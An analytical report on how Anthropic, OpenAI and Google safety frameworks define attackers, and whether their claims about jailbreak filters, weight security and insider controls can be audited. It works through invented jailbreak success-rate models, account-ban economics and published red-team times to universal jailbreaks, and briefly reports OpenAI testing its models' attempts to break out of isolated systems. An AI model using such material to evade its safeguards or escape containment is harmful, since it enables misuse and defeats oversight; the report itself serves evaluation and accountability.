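# Undefined attacker labels in frontier AI safety frameworks and whether safeguard claims can be checked

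## What does a safety framework promise about attackers, and what would checking it take?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tracks in its most capable models, the level of ability at which it will act, and what protections it will then put in place. Most of the risks concern misuse, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or attack the computers that run a power grid. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Companies began publishing them voluntarily, but California and the European Union now attach legal duties to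 some of the contents.

A safety framework guides a company's own decisions and gives outsiders a standard to hold it to. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that limits set in advance create accountability and make outside oversight easier. There is some reason to want that oversight, since researchers who examined earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly and did worst at protecting their models from theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

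### Thresholds and the two kinds of safeguard

Most frameworks use "if-then" rules. The "if" is usually a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum also describes two other triggers. Compute thresholds are based on the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Risk thresholds cap the probability and size of the harm itself, as aviation regulators do with catastrophic failures per flight hour. Nobody can yet estimate the probability and size of harm from AI well, so capability thresholds have become the common compromise.

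A capability threshold often describes a person, because it states what the model would enable somebody to do. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, concerns meaningful help to "novice" actors, compared with the tools available in 2021. The extra ability a model gives someone over a stated baseline is called uplift.

What follows from crossing a threshold depends on the framework. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well. OpenAI applied the Critical rule for the first time in September 2026. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company judged that its model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding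 each step, and that it therefore required stronger safeguards. (The framework itself is in flux: as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August, OpenAI is rewriting it.)

The safeguards come in two kinds. Deployment safeguards limit misuse of a released model. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, classifiers that screen questions and answers, monitoring, and account bans. People attack them with jailbreaks, which are inputs or techniques that get the model to give help they should block. Weight security protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The attackers here are people who break into a network, compromise a software supplier, or are insiders with authorised access to the company's systems.

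METR notes that deployment safeguards work only as long as the developer keeps the model's weights secure. A thief can run a stolen model on private machines, where no classifier screens the traffic and no one can close the account, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. But weight security and deployment safeguards face different attacks, and a person who is good at one kind of attack may be bad at the other. A developer that says its model is safe from misuse is therefore making at least two claims, and evidence for one does not support the other.

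### The parts of a safeguard claim

A safeguard claim states that a given protection holds against a given attacker to a given degree. Here is an invented one, written out in full:

> For six months after release, the classifiers on the public chat product will keep at least 99 in 100 attackers from obtaining working instructions for a pathogen on a named list. An attacker here is a person with an undergraduate biology degree who works alone and spends up to 40 hours and $1,000 on the attempt.

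The claim specifies the protection (the classifiers on one product), the attackers (lone biology graduates with a fixed budget of time and money), the protection's success rate (99 in 100), the period (six months), and the harm to be prevented (instructions for listed pathogens). Someone could recruit a sample of such people, run the test, and find evidence that the claim is true or false, even if they thought the numbers too lax or the attacker too weak.

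A safeguard claim that doesn't specify the attacker is like "x is taller than two metres", which is neither true nor false until someone fills in x. OpenAI's framework has an example in an appendix listing the kinds of claim that could justify releasing a model. The claim labelled "robustness" begins "Users cannot use the model to cause the harm", without specifying which users. A student with a free evening and a team of professional jailbreakers with half a year are both users, and the same safeguard may stop the student but not the team.

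If "users" means all users, a single success by the best-equipped user in the world makes the sentence false. Developers do not appear to intend a claim that strong. Anthropic, for example, says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot make guarantees about a landscape with "continually adaptive attackers". The reader therefore has to assume some narrower group, and two careful readers can assume different groups and reach opposite conclusions from the same test.

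OpenAI recognizes that a safeguard's robustness depends on the attacker. One of the measures of robustness it lists is "success per resources" in red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to test it. This shows how far an attacker gets with a given level of resources, but it gives a pass or a fail only if someone also sets the level the safeguard must withstand. OpenAI says it identifies an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but it does so separately for each deployment, and the general framework contains no such figure for jailbreaks.

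A filter's success rate is not enough to check a safeguard claim, because an attacker's chance of getting through also depends on how many attempts they make. Suppose a filter blocks 99.9 per cent of attempts, and that attempts are independent of each other. A person who gives up after 20 tries has about a 2 per cent chance of getting through, while a person who automates the job and makes 5,000 tries before anyone bans the account has a chance above 99 per cent.

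Some frameworks set thresholds that don't mention attackers. xAI's framework, in the version METR excerpts, requires the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal benchmark about biology and chemistry. Anyone with the benchmark and the model could check this without a description of an attacker. But the result covers only the benchmark's questions. A claim about harm would also require describing an attacker, including who would be asking, how hard they would try to disguise the question, and how many times they would try.

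### The harm-doer and the breaker

The phrase "the attacker", used so far for one person, covers two roles. The harm-doer is the person the model would help cause harm, for instance by explaining a laboratory step. The breaker is the person who gets past the deployment safeguards or steals the weights. Capability thresholds mostly describe harm-doers, while safeguard tests mostly measure breakers.

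The person who breaks a safeguard may or may not be the person who does the harm. A skilled jailbreaker might spend three weeks finding a prompt that reliably defeats a model's refusals, then post it on a forum, where a novice with a little biology copies it and adds a question. If the developer had tested its safeguards by asking novices to invent their own jailbreaks, the safeguards might have passed easily, and this novice would still have got help. Weight theft can create an even wider gap in skill. If a state-backed group steals a model's weights and the file leaks, it can be downloaded by thousands of people who could never have stolen it themselves.

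The mismatch also runs the other way. A veteran virologist may be a very dangerous harm-doer and a clumsy breaker.

A safeguard claim therefore needs to describe each role and explain how the breaker's work reaches the harm-doer. The risk from a published jailbreak depends largely on how long it keeps working. OpenAI lists the time to patch a newly known jailbreak among its possible measures, and the novice in the example above has exactly that long to use it. This is one reason a claim needs to state a period as well as a success rate, because a safeguard can hold on the day of the test and fail a month later after somebody shares a technique.

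Frameworks do not always distinguish the people who would use a model to cause harm from the people who would break its safeguards. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic sets a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons at the point where a "well-resourced team" could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote gives the example of a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programs. The matching recommendation for safeguards, which Anthropic addresses to the whole industry and says it cannot commit to alone, is that even "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" should be unlikely to reliably jailbreak the model or cause catastrophe through unauthorised access to its weights. The footnote is attached only to the team that would cause harm. Readers may also apply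 it to the actors who would attack the safeguards, although a doctorate in a relevant science is little evidence of how well someone can penetrate a corporate network.

### Vague, ambiguous and privately defined labels

An attacker label is a word or phrase that a framework uses for a kind of adversary, such as "novice", "well-resourced" or "sophisticated". A label is operationally defined if two people applying its definition independently would sort the same cases the same way, typically by skill, money, time and access. The framework from Magic, a developer of coding models, comes close. As quoted by METR, its cyber threshold describes one attacker as someone at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on compute. "Talented" is open to interpretation, but two testers working from this description would design fairly similar tests.

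Labels can fall short of this standard in different ways, and the repairs differ.

A vague term has unclear borderline cases. A group with $50 million is well-resourced and a teenager with a laptop is not, but four engineers with $300,000 could be classed either way. Some tests can still settle a claim that a safeguard stops attackers who are not well-resourced. Wherever the line falls, the developer can claim success if the safeguard withstands a group that everyone would call well-resourced, and the claim fails if the teenager gets through. But if the four engineers get through, the developer can say they were well-resourced and so outside the claim, while a critic can say they were not. A cut-off, even a rather arbitrary one, would settle the dispute.

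An ambiguous term has several readings, each of which may be clear. "Novice" can mean a person new to biology or a person new to jailbreaking, and a computer security professional who never studied biology is a novice only in the first sense. Two testers could recruit different people, both follow the framework, and report contradictory results without either making a mistake. A numerical cut-off does not help, because the author has to choose a reading before setting the cut-off. Many disputes about "novices" are probably about whether the word describes the person causing the harm or the person breaking the safeguards, who may not be the same person.

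A privately defined term may be exact, but only for those who can see the definition. OpenAI says that its capability tests approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could extract, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews and approves the threat models. These might well give the adversary's budget in dollars and hours, but if they stay inside the company, an outsider cannot tell whether the public label has a precise meaning. The company can fix this by disclosing the definition, and showing it to one trusted examiner may be enough.

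### What "auditable" means

A safeguard claim is auditable if an independent party with suitable access could determine whether it holds. A party is independent if it does not answer to the developer for its verdict. Suitable access may include confidential material, such as internal threat models, test logs, or a version of the model with some safeguards removed. A claim can thus be auditable without being publicly checkable, as when the developer keeps a definition private. An unresolved ambiguity prevents both public checks and audits, because even an auditor with all of the developer's documents would have to decide what the developer had claimed.

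A safeguard claim can be auditable even if it is false or the safeguards are inadequate. For example, a developer could pass every audit of a precise claim about a weak attacker. Developers could also build excellent safeguards but describe them too vaguely for anyone to confirm that they work.

Checking whether a safeguard claim is true also differs from checking whether the company followed its process. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and company leadership makes the final decision. An outsider could verify from the minutes that the group met, read the evidence and recommended release. That would show that OpenAI had followed its procedure, but not that the safeguards hold against any particular attacker. Anthropic concedes the underlying difficulty when it explains why it now asks for strong arguments instead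 of prescribing fixed measures. It says one party's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, argues in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* that clear problem statements have driven progress in other parts of machine learning and should do the same for safeguards. In the accompanying five-step process, AISI asks developers to begin by stating clearly what requirements their safeguards should satisfy. Stating these first is especially important for attackers, because a developer that describes its adversary only after red-teaming can always fit the description to the attackers who failed.

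## Which attacker labels do current frameworks use, and which are defined?

Developers revise their frameworks often, so what a label means depends on the version. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, but no replacement seems to have appeared by mid-November. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI was still rating new models "High" or "Critical" on 5 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes newer processes, such as safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system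 is acceptably safe in a stated use).

New laws have led companies to write a second set of documents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic says it deals with statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance frameworks.

The labels in the table come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three of the twelve companies on METR's list. Findings about these three may not apply to Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI.

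A framework can define a label by listing attributes, such as training or level of access, by giving an example, or by pointing to another document. An example settles the cases close to it but leaves the label's boundary undefined. A label defined by another document is as clear as the part of that document the developer adopts.

| Label | Framework | Role | How the framework defines it |
|---|---|---|---|
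| Individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds" | Anthropic | Person helped | Example: undergraduate STEM degrees |
| "Well-resourced team" | Anthropic | Person helped | Example: millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs |
| "Low to medium resourced actors" | Google | Person helped | No definition |
| "Novice" | OpenAI | Person helped | Attribute: a basic relevant technical background |
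| "Expert" | OpenAI | Person helped | No definition |
| "Small organizations" | OpenAI, compliance document | Person helped | No definition |
| "Individual users and relatively small teams" | Anthropic | Person attacking | No definition |
| "Well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" | Anthropic | Person attacking | No definition, unless the footnote on "well-resourced team" carries over |
| Any user or team, including those backed by "top-tier states" | Anthropic | Person attacking | Covers everyone |
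| Insiders with "maximal levels of access" | Anthropic | Person attacking | Attribute: access, up to and including the CEO's |
| "Well-resourced non-state external actors" | Google | Person attacking | Indirect example: advanced persistent threat groups |
| "Insider threats" | Google | Person attacking | No definition |
| "OC3 groups" | Google | Person attacking | Reference to RAND |
| "Malicious users" | OpenAI | Person attacking | Example: professional hackers, terrorists |
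| "External and internal adversaries" | OpenAI | Person attacking | No definition |

### The people a model would help

OpenAI's "novice" comes closest to having a real definition. OpenAI explains the word in brackets as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". A third-year microbiology student clearly fits. Most people would also call a school-leaver who never studied science a novice, but he doesn't fit OpenAI's description. A professor of virology fits only if "basic" sets a minimum rather than a maximum. OpenAI presumably means a maximum, since it has a separate threshold for experts. Whether a mechanical engineer is a novice depends on what counts as "relevant".

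The definition therefore settles many cases, but it covers only knowledge, not money, time, helpers or access to a laboratory. One tester could give ten biology undergraduates an afternoon with the model and a written exam, while another gives ten similar students three months and a stocked laboratory. Both would be testing novices in OpenAI's sense, but they could easily disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the framework gives no reason to prefer either test.

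Anthropic's nearest equivalent is individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". This includes the mechanical engineer, since engineering is a STEM field, so testers could recruit different people under two thresholds that look interchangeable. Anthropic also doesn't limit the size of the groups, and a dozen graduates working together might manage things that none of them could do alone.

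Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers help given to "low to medium resourced actors". The label is vague because "medium" has no clear upper limit. It is also ambiguous, because resources could mean money, equipment, staff or expertise. A retired weapons chemist with $5,000 in savings has few resources if the word means money, but unusually good ones if it means expertise. A numerical limit on spending would not settle which meaning Google intends. Version 3.1 of Google's framework added a three-page glossary that defines frontier models, three kinds of threshold, several kinds of assessment, and internal and external deployments, but no kind of actor.

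Google may well have a fuller description of the actor than the framework gives. The threshold refers to uplift in "reference scenarios", which the framework doesn't include. A scenario detailed enough to test against would probably have to specify who is doing what, and with which equipment. If the scenarios do describe the actor, Google has defined the label privately and could make it checkable by showing the scenarios to an examiner.

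Frameworks use different labels for more capable people. OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology covers a model that enables "an expert" to develop a highly dangerous new threat, but OpenAI does not define "expert". A journalist might call a doctoral student in virology an expert even if her supervisor considers her a beginner.

Anthropic explains the "well-resourced team" in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in much more detail. Besides the footnote about millions of dollars and recent PhDs, Anthropic includes three others. They define the scale of harm as comparable to COVID-19 or worse, the "small number" of world-leading specialists for whom the model would substitute as, for example, hundreds, and the point of comparison as, for example, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Two testers working from these notes would still have to choose a budget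 somewhere in the millions and decide how many PhDs count as support, but their assumptions would be roughly similar.

The wording has also changed. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for substantial uplift to "moderately resourced state programs". The current threshold applies to a team that need not belong to a state. Anthropic revised it again in May 2026 to match more closely the threat it had in mind.

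Developers often define the baseline for measuring uplift more precisely than they define the attacker. OpenAI compares a novice's gain with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Google compares uplift with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's baseline, given in a footnote, includes the AI models of 2023, which could already explain a good deal of biology. A developer using Anthropic's baseline will therefore find somewhat less uplift from the same model than one using OpenAI's. An outsider who knew the baselines could correct for this difference, but not for an attacker's budget that was left unstated.

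Cyber thresholds tend to describe the target or the attack rather than the attacker. OpenAI's High threshold applies to a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Google's applies to a model that provides sufficient uplift with "high impact cyber attacks". This makes sense when the model carries out most of the attack, because the user's skill then matters less.

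But in its compliance document, OpenAI describes almost the same capability as uplift to "small organizations". A model that greatly helped a large criminal enterprise but did little for a group of six might meet the description in the *Preparedness Framework* but not the one in the compliance document. OpenAI probably did not intend a difference. It says the two documents together describe its practices, so a regulator must decide whether the extra words narrow the threshold.

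The same document defines harm numerically. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI lowered the threshold and made it more precise for its legal document, but kept the definition of "novice" word for word except for the quotation marks around the term.

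### The people who would jailbreak it

Frameworks describe the attackers whom deployment safeguards must stop in less detail. OpenAI's framework has a class of safeguards "against malicious users". Its examples of such users are professional hackers who automate cyberattacks and terrorists who consult a model to debug a biological weapon. These examples show what the users want from the model but give little information about how well they can defeat a filter.

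OpenAI's robustness claim concerns "malicious users" in the main text of the framework, but only "users" in the appendix. "Malicious" specifies the users' intention but not their ability. It excludes curious and careless users, who were never the ones that were hard to defend against, but still covers anyone from a malicious fourteen-year-old to a malicious intelligence service.

OpenAI gives one other hint about the strength of its adversary. It says its capability tests should approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", where elicitation means getting the most out of a model, for example with extra software or the strongest settings. This implies a capable user, but OpenAI does not say how capable. The standard applies to tests of what the model can do, which OpenAI runs on a version that hardly ever refuses, and not to tests of whether the safeguards hold.

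Anthropic divides its safeguard targets by the size of the attacking group. At the lower weapons threshold, it asks developers to argue convincingly that neither the product nor stolen weights would much raise the chance of a catastrophe caused by "individual users and relatively small teams". This threshold concerns help to people with a basic technical background, but Anthropic doesn't specify the background of the people the safeguards must stop. Taken literally, the target is therefore quite demanding, because it includes the best jailbreaker in the world if he works alone. It is unclear whether a team of fifteen is "relatively small".

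For the same threshold, Anthropic recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft" of weights, a term that describes the circumstances of the theft rather than who commits it. A team of four that spent months planning a burglary would be small, but its theft would not be opportunistic. If the team succeeded, that would count against the goal even if the developer had taken all the recommended precautions.

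In the 2024 and 2025 editions of its deployment standard, Anthropic asked whether safeguards were robust to "persistent" attempts at misuse. The word describes effort over time, so a number of hours would have defined it. Without one, "persistent" could mean three evenings or four months. In the current text, Anthropic instead calls for measures that are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent" by jailbreaking.

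The emphasis has shifted from how long the attacker tries to how well and how long the jailbreak works, which is closer to what matters for harm. But this creates a new borderline. One jailbreak might unlock every answer for six hours until the developer patches it, while another unlocks one answer in four for a year. A developer could say that neither meets the description, because the first isn't sustained and the second isn't very reliable, but a patient person might get what they need from either.

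A neighbouring part of Anthropic's policy once included numbers, such as spending 1% of compute on drawing out a model's abilities. According to the policy's changelog, the 2024 rewrite dropped such specifics and asked testers to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries", because fixed methods go out of date as research advances. An auditor could have checked the 1% figure from billing records, but checking its replacement first requires finding out how much effort Anthropic expects and from which adversaries.

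Google does not name a specific attacker for deployment safeguards. It says tests might suggest that "threat actors are unlikely to be able to circumvent safeguards", and it defines misuse as threat actors using dangerous capabilities to cause harm, so the term covers anyone with bad intentions. Google judges the safeguards adequate when the evidence suggests that the added likelihood of harm from releasing the model has fallen to an acceptable level. In principle, that standard covers every kind of attacker, weighted by how common each kind is, but someone at Google has to estimate those weights. An outsider who sees only the conclusion cannot tell whether a surprising verdict came from strong safeguards or from optimistic assumptions about the attackers.

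One part of Anthropic's current policy sets a standard for defence without describing an attacker. In its own plan for the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", an earlier set of filters. Somebody with both sets could run the same attacks on each and compare the results. The outcome might still depend on the attacks, since a new filter could do better against amateurs and worse against automated search. But this promise is easier to check than one about small teams, because it uses existing classifiers as the benchmark.

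### Does "well-resourced" mean the same thing twice?

Anthropic's footnote describes the team that would build a novel weapon. The required strength of the recommended safeguards depends on whether that description also covers the "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" in the same row of Anthropic's table.

There is a fair case that the footnote's description of the teams also applies to the attackers. The two phrases share an adjective and appear next to each other. The recommendation concerns the harm described in the threshold, and the well-resourced teams are the people who would cause that harm. Anthropic also ends the footnote by explaining that it is thinking of teams that would be realistic for "real-world threat actors", which is nearly the term used for the attackers. On this reading, the safeguards must hold against a program with a few million dollars and some recently qualified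 scientists.

The case against this is in another row, where Anthropic uses the same phrase, "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors", for its threshold on automated AI research. There the phrase is part of an explanation of how to meet a wider goal, that no user or team, including those backed by "top-tier states", should become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. Such a state can spend billions, so if the phrase has the same meaning throughout the policy, the program in the footnote is far too small.

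Both rows also call for security roughly in line with SL4, the second-highest of five security levels that RAND, an American research organisation, devised to match five classes of attacker. For both thresholds, Anthropic ties the requirement to the strongest plausible threat actors who are not bound by a credible safety regime. A group with a few million dollars is unlikely to be among them.

So the phrase more likely refers to the larger attacker, but this is not certain. Anthropic could have meant it to cover different attackers depending on the threat in each row.

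The choice of reading, which depends on the footnote, matters more for a passed test than for a failed one. If eight people with $4 million spend six months attacking the safeguards and produce a jailbreak that works on almost every question, the safeguards have fallen short on either reading, because a defence meant to stop a state should also stop these eight. If they give up without one, the developer has good evidence that it met the bar on the smaller reading, but on the larger one it has learned only that it might still meet the bar. A developer is more likely to publish a pass than a failure.

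Anthropic also does not commit to meeting this bar itself. At the novel-weapons threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider set of uses. If an outsider found that a well-funded team could jailbreak the model, this would show that Anthropic had fallen short of its recommendation to the industry, but not that it had broken a commitment.

### Thieves and insiders

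Google has the most elaborate wording about theft. For its misuse thresholds, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which starts from RAND's second level and adds measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". "Well-resourced" is as unclear here as in other frameworks, and "non-state" is unclear too, because Google lists among the possible added measures red-teaming that simulates well-resourced adversaries, including advanced persistent threat groups. These are skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time, and many of them work for governments.

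Google may be prudently testing against a stronger opponent than the level requires, or it may regard some of these groups as non-state actors. The difference would matter if, for example, a criminal gang that sometimes takes contracts from a government ministry stole a model's weights. Google could say that the gang was acting for a state and so fell outside Level 2+. A critic could reply that Google's own list includes similar groups.

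RAND's report specifies which attackers levels 2, 3 and 4 are each meant to withstand, but it has no level 2+, so the reader has to rely on Google's list of extra measures. Several of these are easy to verify, such as background checks, identity verification and a 24-hour incident team. But Google introduces the list with "may include, for example", so a missing measure would not show that the company had fallen short.

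Google also says in a footnote that it adopts RAND's security goals and principles but not its benchmarks, which are the concrete measures RAND lists for each level. This is reasonable, since RAND itself warns that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. But an auditor could use the benchmarks to check whether each measure is in place, without attacking anything. Without them, the auditor has to judge whether Google's systems would in fact stop a certain class of intruder, and two competent auditors could disagree.

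Google uses one precise attacker label, RAND's OC3, to describe a threat it considers unlikely. It says Level 2+ is enough for weapons-related models because the low to medium resourced actors who would gain most are unlikely to pose a substantial theft threat "at the level of OC3 groups as defined by RAND". OC3 is the third of RAND's five classes of attacker.

The argument also assumes that the actor who steals the weights is the one who builds the weapon, although Google acknowledges one sentence earlier that a leak of the weights could be highly damaging. Low to medium resourced actors could use leaked weights without stealing anything, so their limited ability to steal weights only partly justifies lower security.

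Google is clearer about which attackers its security recommendation excludes. It writes that "well-resourced state actors" might want a model with strong cyber abilities, but that the benefits of higher security probably still don't justify the harm to innovation, partly because automated defences could adapt. An outsider can therefore tell that a theft by a state would not refute the recommendation.

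Even if Google defined its attacker label more precisely, its recommended security level would not be binding. Google can accept a model that falls short of that level if it otherwise judges the security adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. An auditor would have to check these judgements as well as whether the security would stop the attacker.

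OpenAI, by contrast, describes its weight security measures in more detail than the attackers they are meant to stop. It says that its practices protect against "external and internal adversaries", a phrase that covers everyone without describing any particular attacker. It lists security standards, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2, and measures such as multi-factor authentication, encryption and approval of important changes by more than one person. An auditor can check most of these. A valid certificate shows that the company runs its security programme as the standard requires, but not whether the programme would keep out a criminal gang or an intelligence agency.

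OpenAI's compliance document is similar. It has an entry for "insider threats", under which OpenAI screens employees and contractors and monitors for unusual activity, but it names no outside attacker. OpenAI's framework requires internal threat models of how outsiders and insiders might attack, so the company may have described outside attackers internally. A LessWrong forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, includes a wish that OpenAI would discuss which threats and actors it does and does not plan to withstand, with Anthropic's policy as the model.

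Anthropic's description of insiders is the clearest description of an attacker in any of these documents. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" should not be significantly enabled to cause catastrophe. The controls should restrict everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. Companies record who has access, so an auditor could list these people, ask some of them to try to misuse an internal model, and see how far they got. The recommendation goes considerably further than the 2025 version of the policy, which excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard, but it is a recommendation for the industry.

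A developer needs no attacker label when it can test its safeguards against the actual attacker. In its November 2026 account, OpenAI describes how teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems in which it trains and tests them. The attacker OpenAI is worried about here is one of those models, so it can test against that attacker directly. No company can do that with a hostile government, so it needs a written description of the attacker to choose a substitute.

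### The words around the label

Defining the attacker perfectly would not settle most of these claims, because they contain other terms that are open to interpretation. Anthropic's weapons thresholds and safeguard bars depend on "significantly", "reliably" and "unlikely". OpenAI's depend on "meaningful" assistance and on safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google's depend on an "acceptable level".

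Anthropic's goal is that small teams should not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but defining "small team" would not settle which increases are significant. In an invented example, the chance of such an attack in a given year is 1 in 100,000 without the model and 3 in 100,000 with it. The chance has tripled, which sounds significant, but it has risen by only 2 in 100,000, which a developer might call negligible.

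The phrase "unlikely to reliably jailbreak" doesn't specify what share of questions a jailbreak must work on to be "reliable", or how small the share of attackers who find one must be for success to be "unlikely". If 3 of 20 attacking teams find a jailbreak that works on 60% of questions, a strict reader and a lenient one will disagree about whether the safeguard passed, even if they agree on all the facts.

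The same frameworks define automated AI research more exactly than they define attackers. Anthropic counts AI research as automated when models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Its alternative test is progress at twice the fastest rate over at least three generations of models. OpenAI's similar test requires a generation's worth of improvement to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running.

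These definitions have been hard to write. Anthropic changed its version in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But it published a definition, found cases that the definition handled badly, and fixed it publicly. The changelog lists no comparable work since February on the attackers that safeguards should resist. Anthropic can measure its own research staff more easily than outside attackers, who have a motive to hide.

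### Which side gets the definitions?

In the table, the labels for people attacking come with some definition or example about as often as the labels for people helped. Three of the six labels for people helped have one, as do five of the nine for people attacking, if a phrase that covers everybody counts.

For people a model might help, OpenAI and Anthropic specify a level of education, and Anthropic adds a rough budget for its well-resourced team. A tester could start recruiting from those details. For attackers, the usable definitions are Anthropic's insiders, whom it identifies by access, and the RAND class that Google mentions to explain why it recommends no more than Level 2+. The hackers and terrorists in OpenAI's framework are examples of motive. Google's persistent threat groups fit badly with the label they illustrate. A bar that covers every user doesn't help a tester decide which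 users to recruit.

The gap is widest for jailbreaking. None of the three companies' frameworks specifies how much skill, money or time an outsider has when trying to defeat the safeguards on a released model. Yet almost anyone can try, since the product is open to the public and an attempt costs little. A tester checking whether those safeguards meet their stated bar has to choose what skill, money and time to assume.

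## How does the choice of attacker change the result of a safeguard test?

Suppose a developer promises that a filter will stop at least 90% of "persistent" attackers, and that each attempt to get past it succeeds with probability 0.002. (These numbers are invented.) If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes *n* of them succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.998ⁿ. For 50 attempts that is about 9.5%, so the filter narrowly meets the developer's promise. For 2,000 attempts it is about 98%, so the filter stops only about 2% of attackers.

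The result changes from pass to fail at the 53rd attempt. Somebody typing by hand might make 50 attempts in an evening, while a simple program could make 2,000. Either could reasonably count as persistent, so the developer and a critic could agree on exactly how strong the filter is and still disagree about whether it met its standard.

### Skill, learning and bans

Real attempts are rarely independent. The table shows what share of attackers get through at least once under three invented assumptions.

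| Assumption | 50 attempts | 500 attempts | 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt by anyone has a 0.2% chance | 9.5% | 63% | 98% |
| 4% of attackers have a 5% chance per attempt, and the rest have none | 3.7% | 4% | 4% |
| Attackers learn: the chance is 0.001% on the first attempt and rises by 0.001 points each time | 1.3% | 71% | Almost 100% |

In the middle row, 4% of attackers are good at jailbreaking and the rest can't do it. The average attempt still succeeds 0.2% of the time, so a tester who pooled everyone's attempts would report the same figure as in the top row. But persistence hardly matters here, and the claim about the filter holds however long people try. The claim fails if the tester recruits only from the skilled 4%, because 92% of them get through within 50 attempts.

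In the bottom row, attackers learn from each refusal. The filter in that row looks much stronger than the one in the top row if the test stops after 50 attempts, but it is weaker by 500 attempts. A short test can therefore mislead evaluators about which of two safeguards is better.

Account bans make the number of attempts depend partly on money. Suppose the developer closes an account after 40 blocked attempts. If each attempt has a constant 0.2% chance of success, a person with one account has a 7.7% chance of getting through before the ban, and the claim about the filter holds again. Making 2,000 attempts takes 50 accounts. At $5 per account, that costs $250, which a student could afford. If the developer checks identity documents and a usable account costs $200, the total is $10,000. With the same filter, a developer could therefore truthfully say that it stops most poorly resourced attackers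 if accounts are expensive, but not if they are cheap.

A single success may also be of little use to the attacker. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that AI would mostly add to the risk of weapons by helping with long processes that require repeated interactions. An attacker who needed 30 separate answers, each with a 0.2% chance per attempt, would need about 15,000 attempts on average. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most or all harmful requests, only has to search once, so testers tend to measure how long it takes to find one.

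### How long experts take

Proxy attackers, the people or programs that play the attacker in a test, have been professionals in most published safeguard tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the institute's attempts to break the biological misuse safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model, because a publicly known weakness was enough, but finding one for the later model took more than 7 hours and a new technique. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

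These times are useful for comparing the two models, but they don't show whether either met a set standard. If a developer had promised to withstand an expert for one hour, the earlier model would have failed and the later one would have passed, but a developer that had promised to withstand a novice for a month could learn little from either time. The institute expects a novice to take far longer to develop an attack like the one that took 7 hours, but it doesn't estimate how long. The gap between novices and experts probably isn't constant either. On the earlier model, a novice who knew where to look might have done nearly as well as the expert, because somebody else had already done the hard part.

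The time a jailbreak takes also depends on the type of harm. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts it at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute's red team, which Xander Davies leads, took about six hours in 2026 to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A developer that cites a biology test as evidence about its model in general may overstate the model's safeguards, because companies have usually put their strongest defences on biology.

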